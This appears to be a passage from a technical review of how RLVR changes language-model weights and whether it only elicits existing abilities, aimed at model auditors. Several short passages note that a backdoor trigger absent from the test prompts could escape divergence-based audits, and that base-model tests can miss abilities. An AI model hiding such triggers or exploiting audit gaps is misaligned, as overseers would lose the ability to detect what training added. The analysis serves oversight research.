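The sign-flip test shows that the large effect of RLVR deltas for their size depends on which weights go up and which go down. Shiromani kept the size of every weight's change but chose its direction at random, which leaves the length of the delta and the list of changed weights the same. Randomizing the directions removed more than 99% of the effect on the outputs for every RLVR and DPO delta in the first table, and about 70% for SFT. It made little difference for the pretraining windows.

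Suppose 400 weights all feed into the score of one token, and training changes each weight just enough to raise the score by 0.001. Together they raise it by 0.4, even though no single weight is important and no single change is large. If the signs were random, most of the changes would cancel and the score would typically move by only 0.02 (√400 × 0.001). KL divergence grows with the square of the change in score, so the coordinated changes produce 400 times as much divergence as the random ones.

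The same reasoning explains why randomly dropping nine in ten of the changes in OLMo 2 1B's RLVR delta, and enlarging the rest to compensate, did only about 2% damage. If one keeps each change with probability $p$, the expected damage as a share of the delta's own effect is about

$$\frac{1-p}{p\,\rho_{\text{sign}}}$$

where $\rho_{\text{sign}}$ is the figure from the sign-flip test. For that delta it is 474, which gives 1.9%. For an SFT delta with a value of 3.5, the formula gives more than 250%, and nothing useful would be left.

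An auditor who stores only which weights changed, or how much each one changed, therefore loses most of the evidence about what an RLVR stage did. These results concern output probabilities, though, and Shiromani didn't test whether flipping the signs also removes the gain in accuracy.

### Thirteen trained numbers

A coordinated change to billions of weights can have a very short description. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues looked for the fewest trainable values with which a model could still learn mathematics. Their method, TinyLoRA, can train as few as one value, whereas the smallest ordinary LoRA on Qwen2.5-7B has about 2.5 million, according to *How Low Can You Go* (2026), a later study of the same question.

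It starts by splitting each weight matrix $W$ into components and keeping the two largest, which the matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe. Training leaves all of these fixed and changes only how they combine:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^{\top}$$

Each $P_i$ is a fixed, random two-by-two matrix, and training adjusts only the $v_i$. Different weight matrices can share the same $v_i$, so adjusting one value can change many matrices at once.

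With 13 such values (26 bytes in bf16), GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With 120 values the model reached 95%, and with a single value it gained about 4 points. SFT with the same method reached only 83% with 13 values and 84% with 120. The SFT runs trained on supplied solutions rather than the model's own answers, so part of the gap may come from the text rather than the training objective.

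The gain of 15 points depends on a low starting score. Elsewhere in the same paper, under a different set-up, the untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K and the model with 13 trained values scores 91.8%. Twelve points of difference between two tests of one untrained model probably reflect prompts and answer formats more than mathematics. The harder benchmarks leave more room for improvement:

| Values trained | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average of six benchmarks |
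|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 3.3% | 30.0% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 74.6% | 16.0% | 54.5% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 76.6% | 16.7% | 57.5% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 78.2% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 55.2% |

Training 13 values produced about two thirds of the average gain from full training, and training 196 produced 87%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the differences in that column are less certain than those in the other columns.

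Rebuilding the trained model requires the 26 bytes, the original model (which supplies $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$), the random matrices or the seed that generates them, and the rule for which weight matrices share which values. Only the 26 bytes come from the training rewards, so it is reasonable to leave out the rest when measuring what training added. The finished delta changes most of the model's billions of weights, not just 13, so an auditor who subtracted the original model from the trained one at full precision would find changes nearly everywhere.

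Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained values as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and hardly improved with fewer than five. Larger models needed fewer values than smaller ones. All the tasks were mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have had the knowledge and mainly learned a different style of answering, such as writing longer answers.

### Bits per episode

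*LoRA Without Regret*, published by John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, uses a simple argument from information theory to predict that reinforcement learning needs little capacity. In SFT, every token of an example answer provides information, so the total grows with the length of the answer. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, an episode (one complete answer) may run to thousands of tokens, but its reward provides at most one bit.

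One bit is the maximum, for a question that the model answers correctly half the time. If the chance of success is $q$, the reward carries

$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits on average, which is 0.81 at a success rate of 25% and 0.08 at 1%.

One of the company's experiments used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers to each, so the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits. The smallest LoRA for the model it trained, Llama 3.1 8B, has 3 million trainable values. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training produced 5.3 million answers and therefore at most 5.3 million bits of reward, or about 670 kilobytes. At least 94 billion of its weights changed, so the rewards supplied at most about one bit for every 18,000 changed weights. Nearly all the detail in such a delta must come from the starting weights, the prompts, and the random choices the model made while writing its answers, rather than from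 the rewards.

The experiments agreed with the prediction. Rank-1 LoRA matched full training on two sets of mathematics problems with Llama 3.1 8B. On a larger and harder set, Qwen3-8B learned at almost the same pace with either method and came to check and revise its work in the same way.

The limit is looser when the reward is more detailed than pass or fail. Olmo 3's training, for example, includes scores from another language model, and some developers reward individual steps of an answer. The argument also doesn't show that every adapter with enough capacity will learn. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on difficult mathematics with LoRA at eight different ranks. Accuracy was 79.3% at rank 1, 73.1% at rank 64 and 4.7% at rank 128. The high-rank versions had enough capacity but became unstable under the training settings used, which differed from those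 at Thinking Machines Lab. With the same data, the best LoRA results for Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 8B, two other models of similar size, were below 3%. The starting model evidently mattered far more than the number of trainable values.

### Full-rank deltas with one useful direction

The first weight comparisons found that full RLVR training produces weight changes of nearly full rank, but several 2026 studies report that a single direction accounts for most of the gain. Both findings can be true because rank counts directions regardless of their size or usefulness.

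Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, split the delta of each weight matrix into components:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots$$

with $\sigma_1$ the largest. They build on an earlier finding that the first component alone gives almost the same reasoning ability as the full delta. But this works only after scaling the component up until it is as long as the whole delta. At its original size it is too small to have much effect, since the many smaller components together make up most of the delta's length. If the first component held 4% of the squared length, for instance, one would have to multiply it by five.

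The rest of the delta does not seem to be pure noise. Ye and colleagues replaced the full delta with the enlarged first component in five models and tested them on tasks other than mathematics. In one 7-billion-weight Qwen model, the score on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test, fell from 77.4% to 73.2%, and the instruction-following score fell from 78.2% to 74.6%. Most of the other models trained only with RLVR showed similar losses. The team concludes that the smaller components preserve these abilities.

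Enlarging the first component may have caused the damage instead. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which appears to be that model's starting point, scored 78.3% on SafetyBench and 78.7% on following instructions without the delta. If neither removing the whole delta nor keeping all of it does much harm, enlarging one component is a more likely cause than removing the rest. Testing the first component at its original size would help to show which explanation is right.

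Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, use "rank-1" in another sense. They saved a model at every training step, wrote each matrix's delta as one long list of numbers, and looked for the single direction that best described how that list changed over time. Such a direction can have full rank when it is turned back into a matrix. When each matrix could move only along its own direction, three Qwen models kept nearly all of their improvement on competition mathematics.

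The distance travelled along this direction grew almost linearly, with an $R^2$ above 0.98 for most matrices (1 would be a perfect fit). In one example matrix, this direction accounted for 81% of the variation that the top five directions captured. Neither figure is strong evidence that the weights moved steadily in one direction, because a pure random walk in very many dimensions would give about 0.96 and 84%.

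The forecasts are more convincing. Wei and colleagues extended the line from the first 15% of training and obtained a 1.5-billion-weight model that scored 71.6%, against 71.5% for the fully trained model and 48.2% for the untrained one. Extending the line would not work this well if the weights were following a random walk. But the forecasts fail if the line is extended too far. When they extended the first 50 steps of an 8-billion-weight model's training to step 1,000, accuracy fell to 22.7%, far below the untrained model's 73.9%. These experiments covered only GRPO on mathematics.

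### A few tokens decide the answer

Changes to the outputs are also concentrated at a minority of tokens. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared a 32-billion-weight base model with two versions trained by different RLVR recipes, SimpleRL and DAPO. The team measured how far each trained model's probabilities differed from the base model's at every token of the trained model's answers to AIME 2024 problems. The difference was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. After SFT, many more positions differed. The main measurements ignored very unlikely tokens, but the pattern held when the team estimated the full distributions.

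To find out whether the remaining positions matter, the team had the two models write answers together. One model wrote by default, and the other chose the token wherever their probabilities differed by more than a set threshold. The results for AIME 2024 were:

| Default writer | Source of replacements | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy without replacements | Accuracy with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
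| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Accuracy changed gradually as the number of replacements rose, so no single token was decisive. Where the models disagreed, the trained model's preferred token was usually among the base model's top three. On AIME 2025, 13 replacements per answer were enough to raise the base model's accuracy from 5.3% to over 14%, slightly above SimpleRL's own score.

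Like TinyLoRA's 26 bytes, these small counts are incomplete. They leave out the choice of which tokens to replace, which is part of what the trained model learned and required running it at every position. In a follow-up, *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the same team found that replacing tokens at random raised accuracy much more slowly. The most efficient rule replaced a token when the trained model gave it a much lower probability than the base model did, and it needed to replace about 10% of tokens. Rules based only on how much the two models' predictions differed needed to replace more.

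Small differences at a few points can matter this much because errors compound. If an answer depends on ten choices and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, the whole answer is right 3% of the time. At 90% per choice, it is right 35% of the time. KL divergence also accumulates, since the divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. An average of 0.0034 per token, as in the small GRPO run, would come to 3.4 over an answer of 1,000 tokens, even though the two models would look almost the same at a typical token.

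### What could set a limit

Neither the length of a weight change nor the number of weights it affects usefully limits how much it can alter behaviour. Evolution strategies moved a model's weights 87 times as far as GRPO did, but reached the same accuracy and shifted the outputs less. Thirteen numbers can control changes to billions of weights. SGD reached about the same accuracy as AdamW after changing only 0.01% of the weights.

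Length does give a limit when combined with the model's sensitivity. If $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest value that the Fisher information takes in any direction, then for small deltas

$$\mathrm{KL} \le \tfrac12\,\lambda_{\max}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

In practice this is likely to be very loose, because the most sensitive direction can be thousands of times more sensitive than a typical one. Measuring the KL divergence of the actual delta is more informative. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any behaviour that one can recognise in an answer, such as a refusal or a particular recommendation, changes by at most

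$$\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$$

where KL is the divergence for the whole answer. A value of 0.02 limits the change to 10 percentage points. A value of 3.4 gives no limit at all, since the formula returns more than 100%. The guarantee also covers only the prompts that the auditor measured. A backdoor whose trigger is missing from the test prompts could leave the measured divergence close to zero.

The length of an update's shortest description limits how much specific information training could have stored. Thirteen bf16 values amount to 208 bits, so at most $2^{208}$ different updates are possible. If training chooses among them using 7,500 problems, a textbook bound guarantees, with 95% confidence, that accuracy on new problems of the same kind is at most about 10 points lower than on the training problems. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*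 (2026) uses TinyLoRA to obtain guarantees of this type. The same textbook bound is useless for an update with billions of free values.

Specifying an arbitrary trigger of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 50 bits, so 208 bits could encode at most four such triggers. But an update needs very little information to strengthen or suppress a behaviour the model already has. One bit is enough to choose between two behaviours that the original weights contain.

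## Whether small changes show that reinforcement learning only elicits existing abilities

Elicitation means getting a model to use an ability it already has, rather than giving it a new one. Many researchers believe that reinforcement learning mostly elicits existing abilities, and the small size of its weight changes seems to support this view. If training can only bring out what the base model already contains, auditors could find the limits of what later versions could do by thoroughly testing the base model before anyone trains it further. But people mean different things by "already contains", and the evidence is much stronger for some meanings than for others.

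### Three meanings of "already there"

The most common meaning is that the base model produces correct answers if someone samples it often enough. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will usually fail on a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

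Other researchers call an ability "existing" if the model has the parts of the skill, even if it doesn't combine them. Still others mean only that a small weight change can produce the ability, whatever the model did before.

A model can satisfy one of these and fail another. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each step right 30% of the time. It can sometimes do every step, but it completes the whole solution only about six times in a million, so even 1,024 attempts have just a 0.6% chance of including a success. Raising the success rate on each step to 90% would raise the success rate of a single attempt to 35%. A program with no mathematical ability can also succeed by chance. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (2026), which distinguishes between sampling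 a full solution and carrying out its parts, warns about accidental successes of this kind and treats pass@k as only one practical measure.

A small intervention can also produce behaviour that sampling would practically never have found. For example, an instruction to replace every "a" in a reply with 1, every "e" with 2 and so on takes less than a hundred bytes and changes no weights, but it makes a model write text that it would practically never have written unprompted. The model already had the abilities this requires, because it knew the alphabet and could follow instructions.

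### The argument from size

According to the argument from size, the skill of solving mathematics problems is far too complicated to write down in a few bytes, so if an update of a few bytes produces it, the model must already have had it.

The argument that reinforcement learning only elicits existing abilities is strongest for TinyLoRA, which trained just 13 numbers. Those numbers take up 26 bytes, which can't hold a method for solving school mathematics problems, and the model already got at least 76% of GSM8K right before this training. Morris and colleagues also mention evidence that Qwen models may have seen similar problems during pretraining.

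Even here, the argument shows only that the model already had most of what it needed. The rule "Apply the inner function first, then the outer one" is about 50 characters long, yet a model that learns it could go from never solving a nested problem to solving it often. A short update may also be hard to find. A 50-bit number fits in seven bytes, but guessing it takes more than 500 trillion attempts on average. And a few bytes can hold something entirely new if it is simple enough, such as a backdoor trigger.

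Tiny updates don't always produce the whole gain. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, Morris and colleagues found that training 196 values produced 29% of the average gain from full training, training 392 produced 70%, and training 100,352 produced 80%. The figures for full training come from another team's run, so differences in set-up may explain part of the remaining gap.

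The argument is weaker still for long runs that train all the weights, because weights can move a short distance and still encode a lot of information. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rewards could have carried up to 670 kilobytes of information, about as much as the text of a long novel. Training may have used only a little of that, but the limit is high enough to allow for plenty of new procedures. Nvidia's first ProRL model moved by only 0.3% of its weights' norm, though 62% of the weights changed, and its developers report that it gained abilities its starting model lacked. If they are right, a model can gain new abilities even when its weights move very little.

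*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that weights move along nearly straight lines during RLVR. It takes this as support for elicitation, because training seems to strengthen tendencies that appear early instead of searching for new ones. But a straight path doesn't show whether the starting model could already do what the final model does, since a network's behaviour can change abruptly as its weights move along a straight line. A direct test would track the weight delta and pass@k in the same run. Published studies mostly measure one or the other, so the main evidence comes from behaviour.

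### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) started most of the current debate. It compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, it used a Llama model with 8 billion weights and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion. Both versions of each model received the same prompts, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer.

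With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better than the base models. As the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems that includes a lot of physics, the 32-billion-weight base model was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one of the team's own runs, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell as training went on.

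Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts, and the trained model solves one of them 90% of the time and the other never. With one attempt each, the base model averages 5% and the trained model 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both and the trained model only one. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern on Minerva, where training increased both the number of problems with accuracy near 100% and the number with zero accuracy. The trained model falls behind with many attempts partly because its answers vary less, but it still fell behind when the researchers raised the randomness of its sampling to match the base model's.

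Ye and colleagues suggest that the trained models overfit to the training rewards. They interrupted GRPO every ten steps and kept only the largest component of the change to each weight matrix. The model then earned lower rewards on the training problems than after full training but did about as well on the test problems, so some of what the model learned in full training helped only on the training problems.

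Because a base model might reach the right number by luck, Yue and colleagues manually checked the solutions to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, they looked at problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base and trained models had each solved 25 such problems, with at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's and 23 of the trained model's. On AIME 2024, five of the base model's six clear cases included a sound solution. Programming problems are a useful check because guessing is nearly impossible when the code must pass a set of unit tests, and the curves crossed there too. However, the programming models had some post-training before RLVR, so that comparison is with the checkpoint just before RLVR, not with a model fresh from pretraining.

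The team also measured how predictable the trained model's answers were to the base model, and found them about as predictable as the base model's own more typical answers. They concluded that the reasoning paths were already in the base model. This is weaker evidence than the pass@k curves, because it rests on two AIME problems with 16 answers from each model, and because an average over all tokens hides the few that matter most. *Sparse but Critical* found that replacing about 4% of the tokens in an answer was enough to triple the base model's accuracy. An answer can therefore be predictable to the base model at 96% of its tokens and still contain a sequence of choices that the model would rarely make.

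By contrast, a Qwen model trained by distillation to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers scored well above its base model at every value of $k$ tested. Yue and colleagues therefore don't think a base model limits all later training. Their claim concerns reinforcement learning as developers practised it in early 2025, and they left open whether more of it would eventually surpass the base model.

Some later results agree with theirs. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token, but solved after reinforcement learning. The original model solved all 29 at least once when it was sampled 64 times on each. However, it was right in 23.5% of single attempts, so it already did fairly well on these problems. The result shows that testing a model only once per problem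 can be misleading, but it is weak evidence about problems near the limit of the model's ability.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k gives base models credit for lucky guesses. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if the final answer is correct and so is the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that the model writes before answering. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so they had an 8-billion-weight DeepSeek model check each one several times, and they themselves confirmed some of its judgments on the hardest problems.

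They compared Qwen2.5-32B with the version trained by the DAPO recipe. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning was graded too, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. AIME 2025 is the better test because its problems came out after the base model's training data ended. There was little difference on MATH-500 and a set of AMC competition problems, because the base model soon found sound solutions to those too. On Minerva, the trained model was no better.

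The paper also explains why a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Let $p_c$ be the share of a model's answers with correct reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that correct reasoning gives the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that incorrect reasoning does. The average advantages under GRPO are then

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{for correct reasoning,}\qquad \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{for incorrect reasoning}$$

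where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With $p_c$ at 0.2, $\alpha$ at 0.9 and $\beta$ at 0.1, correct reasoning gets 1.46 and incorrect reasoning −0.36. As long as correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does, training favours it.

This is a good reason to distrust large-$k$ results on problems with short numerical answers, but it doesn't refute elicitation. The formula describes how correct reasoning becomes more common, which requires $p_c$ to be above zero. The base model also produced some sound AIME solutions, though fewer. A gap that remains at 1,024 attempts might close at 10,000. The measurements also depend on a small model's ability to spot errors in long mathematical arguments.

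Researchers have also looked for new abilities inside the model, with conflicting results. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 model through 13 checkpoints of training on GSM8K. They planted mistakes in worked solutions and trained probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity) to detect them. The probes' AUROC (the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one) stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, so the model's internal representation of mistakes did not become clearer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features related to reasoning that were inactive early in training and active by the end, and concludes that RLVR built them from scratch. But a feature can already exist and be inactive because nothing in the model's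 early answers activates it. Showing that training created the feature would require trying to activate it in the base model, for example by having that model read the trained model's answers.

### Rewards that carry no information

The clearest evidence for elicitation comes from training with rewards unrelated to correctness. In June 2025 Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared to 29.1 with correct rewards. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the gain must have come from the model, the prompts or the training procedure.

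At first the gain seemed specific to Qwen. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest of the text for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, so Qwen had probably seen many of the problems before. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that random rewards push the model towards recalling stored answers instead of working them out. If so, training would still be eliciting something, but it would be memory rather than mathematical skill.

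The other explanations concern how training works. Random rewards are equally likely to make an answer more or less likely, so on average they should have no effect. The original proposal was that clipping upsets this balance and favours what the model already tends to do, which for Qwen's mathematics models includes reasoning in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) re-examined the effect with training data that its team believes Qwen had not seen. It found that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, partly because the studies use different prompts, models and clipping settings.

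*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes it harder to attribute the effect to memorised test problems in one model family. Its team trained an OLMo 2 checkpoint on prompts of random tokens, with rewards decided by a coin toss. When an instruction to solve a mathematics problem preceded the random tokens, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% after 500 steps. Training on the random tokens without the instruction gave a very different result. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics, so the training can only have made the model use abilities it already had, perhaps by getting it to write out solutions consistently.

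These experiments show that reinforcement learning can produce a large gain without teaching the model anything new, but they don't rule out that correct rewards sometimes teach new abilities. In the original experiment, correct rewards added almost 8 points more than random ones, and a benchmark on which random rewards do nearly as well is a poor test for new abilities.

### Combining skills the model already has

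A fairer test needs a task that can't have appeared in the model's pretraining data. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented one with 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels or rotating the letters. The functions had meaningless names such as func_16. Llama 3.1 8B first learned each function separately. The team showed it the definitions only while it generated the training answers and removed them before fine-tuning, so the model had to remember what each name stood for.

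In the next stage, the model practised on either single functions or pairs in which one function's output is the other's input. The test problems used functions it had not practised on in this stage. The team compared reinforcement learning with rejection fine-tuning, which repeatedly samples answers and trains the model to imitate the correct ones.

| Second stage of training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
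|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs also raised accuracy on four nested functions from 1% to about 15%, although the model had never practised on more than two. Before this training, most of its mistakes came from ignoring or misreading the nesting. Afterwards it never ignored the nesting, and mainly got individual functions wrong. The skill carried over to Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle, but only if the model had separately learned the basics of Countdown. Accuracy on three-number problems was then 35%, compared with 17% without the second stage.

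On problems with one or two functions, the model from before the second stage caught up when given more attempts, as in the study by Yue and colleagues. On harder problems the gap widened instead. With five functions, it grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 points at 1,024. Yuan and colleagues conclude that earlier studies missed new abilities because they used problems that the base models could already solve.

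The model learned something new as measured by pass@k, but the component skills weren't new, since it knew the functions beforehand and had surely seen nested functions in pretraining. Fine-tuning on single functions may have taught it to expect only one, in which case reinforcement learning partly reversed that effect. But that can't easily explain why rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs did so much worse. The learning rate was 0.000001, a third of DeepSeek's, so the weight change may well have been small, though the paper doesn't report it.

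Other experiments also show that practising skills separately isn't enough for a model to learn to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on those skills but mostly failed problems that needed two at once. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found the same pattern, and also that practising combined tasks improved the individual skills.

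It is less clear whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills without any examples of combining them. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of algebra problems in which each part needs the previous result. After SFT that included some two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, reinforcement learning achieved nothing, even though the model could solve each part. *Select and Improve* notes that this is in tension with the result of Yuan and colleagues.

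The difference may come from how often the model succeeds at the start, since GRPO provides no learning signal when every answer in a group is wrong. If a model solves a problem in one attempt in a thousand, only 1.6% of groups of 16 answers will contain a correct one, compared with 99% if it solves the problem in one attempt in four. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, which their model could already solve if sampled enough, whereas *Select and Improve* started with chains of three or more. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports the same difficulty on chains of four string functions. Accuracy stayed below 3% with direct reinforcement learning, but a warm-up on worked combinations raised it to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%.

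*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses limited help from a teacher model on problems slightly too hard for the model being trained, to avoid groups in which every sampled answer is wrong. Pass@256 improved more consistently than under ordinary RLVR, but some of the new reasoning comes from the teacher, so the method is partly distillation.

### Longer training and known pretraining data

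ProRL tested whether the early studies had stopped training too soon. In May 2025 its developers reported many tasks on which the starting model failed however often they sampled it, while the trained model succeeded every time. They attributed earlier negative results to short runs on a single subject. But Wen and colleagues point out that ProRL also reported a drop in pass@k, so the model evidently improved on some tasks and got worse on others. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found a smaller gain from longer training. Restarting a run that seemed to have levelled off and continuing for 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when the scoring ignored formatting. The paper concludes that short training mainly teaches a format that brings out existing ability, and that longer training can add a modest amount of real reasoning.

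Outsiders rarely know all of a released model's pretraining data, so they can't be sure that an ability is new. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by pretraining its own models on artificial reasoning tasks built from known operations. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were difficult for the model but within its reach. These conditions fit most of the conflicting results. GSM8K leaves a strong model little room to improve, and long chains of functions are out of reach for a model that has never practised short ones.

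*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, July 2026) uses a similar design, an artificial grammar with a known pretraining distribution, and concludes that RL builds new strategies. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, arguing that RLVR improves the model's performance on sub-tasks it can already solve until it can link them into solutions that were absent before.

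Results for agents, which search for information or use tools over several steps, are also mixed. *KARL* (2026) trained search agents and found that the best score among $k$ attempts rose at every value of $k$ tested, with some successes on prompts that the model had never solved. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) concludes from one set of measurements that training mainly shifts an agent towards search strategies the base model already used. It found that 83.9% of the RL-trained agent's search sequences did not appear in any of the base model's attempts at the same problem, against 97.7% after SFT. These figures are hard to interpret without a comparison between two batches of answers from the same unchanged model, which would also differ in many of their exact search terms.

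These papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Reinforcement learning on problems the base model can sometimes solve mostly makes the model solve them more reliably. With suitable practice problems, it can also teach a model to combine skills in ways that almost never appeared in its samples before training. The experiments don't show it creating the underlying skills from nothing. Most of them use models with at most 32 billion weights and far less training than a frontier developer can afford, so they are weak evidence of what a much larger run could do.

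### What tests of a base model can rule out

If reinforcement learning only made existing solutions more likely, an auditor could test the base model on a dangerous task, and a low enough success rate would be reassuring about every model that developers later trained from it in this way. But the test would need a very large number of attempts. A model that fails all 1,000 attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. If the true rate is one in 100,000, a test of that size has only a 1% chance of producing a success. Training on the scale of DeepSeek-R1-Zero samples 5.3 million answers. If a tenth of them dealt with the task, about five would succeed, and training could start to reinforce them.

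The results on combined skills are a bigger problem for this approach, because a developer doesn't have to train on the task that the auditor tested. Yuan and colleagues' model improved on chains of five functions by practising on pairs. An auditor who had tested only the long chains would have seen almost no successes and wrongly concluded that reinforcement learning couldn't produce the ability. Testing the parts as well would have given some warning, but it also produces false alarms, since a model may have all the parts of a task and never learn to combine them. Testing easier versions of the dangerous task is more informative. If the model sometimes succeeds at two steps out of five, reinforcement learning has some successes to build on.

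Any limit also depends on how developers train the model later. Distillation brings in solutions from another model, and Yue and colleagues found that it took a model beyond what its base could do. A curriculum with hints from a teacher partly does the same. Before relying on tests of a base model, an auditor would need to know that later training used only the model's own answers, which the size of the weight delta can't establish.

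An auditor who has the weights can train the model briefly as part of the test, as well as sample from it. The experiments with random rewards suggest that even training without correct answers can reveal ability that ordinary prompts miss, and methods such as TinyLoRA make short runs easy to store and repeat. If the ability appears, the auditor knows that brief training is enough to bring it out. A developer with more computing power or better practice problems may still be able to produce an ability that this test misses, so the auditor also has to test the model after the developer trains it.

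## Reading what was trained from the difference between two checkpoints

An auditor who has checkpoints from before and after a training stage can examine the difference in weights to find out what that stage taught the model. Researchers call this comparison model diffing.

A small delta can be as easy to read as a large one. Most of the methods below depend on a delta's direction and very little on its length, so scaling it down a hundredfold would give much the same result. Other changes mixed into the same delta are a much bigger problem, and their number depends mostly on which checkpoints the auditor compares.

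### Which checkpoint to subtract

Auditors often have only a base model and the finished one, and the delta between them is a poor place to look for the effects of RLVR. In Shiromani's measurements, SFT moved Olmo 3's weights by about 0.15 of their norm, while RLVR moved the models he examined by 0.0005 to 0.0015. When two changes point in unrelated directions, their squared lengths add up, so RLVR's share of the squared difference lies between

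$$\left(\frac{0.0005}{0.15}\right)^2 \approx 0.00001 \quad\text{and}\quad \left(\frac{0.0015}{0.15}\right)^2 = 0.0001$$

or from a hundred-thousandth to a ten-thousandth. The upper figure comes from an RLVR run that started from the base model, in which case the base model is the right one to subtract. Where RLVR followed SFT and DPO, its largest displacement was 0.0011, which would make its share about one part in 19,000. The share is larger if SFT moved the weights less. For Tülu 3 8B, it is about one part in 1,300.

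Even an unusually concentrated RLVR delta would be hard to find when mixed with an SFT delta. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 4,096 independent directions. An SFT delta of 0.15 spread evenly over them has a length of 0.15/√4096, or about 0.0023, in each one, which is more than twice the length of an entire RLVR delta of 0.001.

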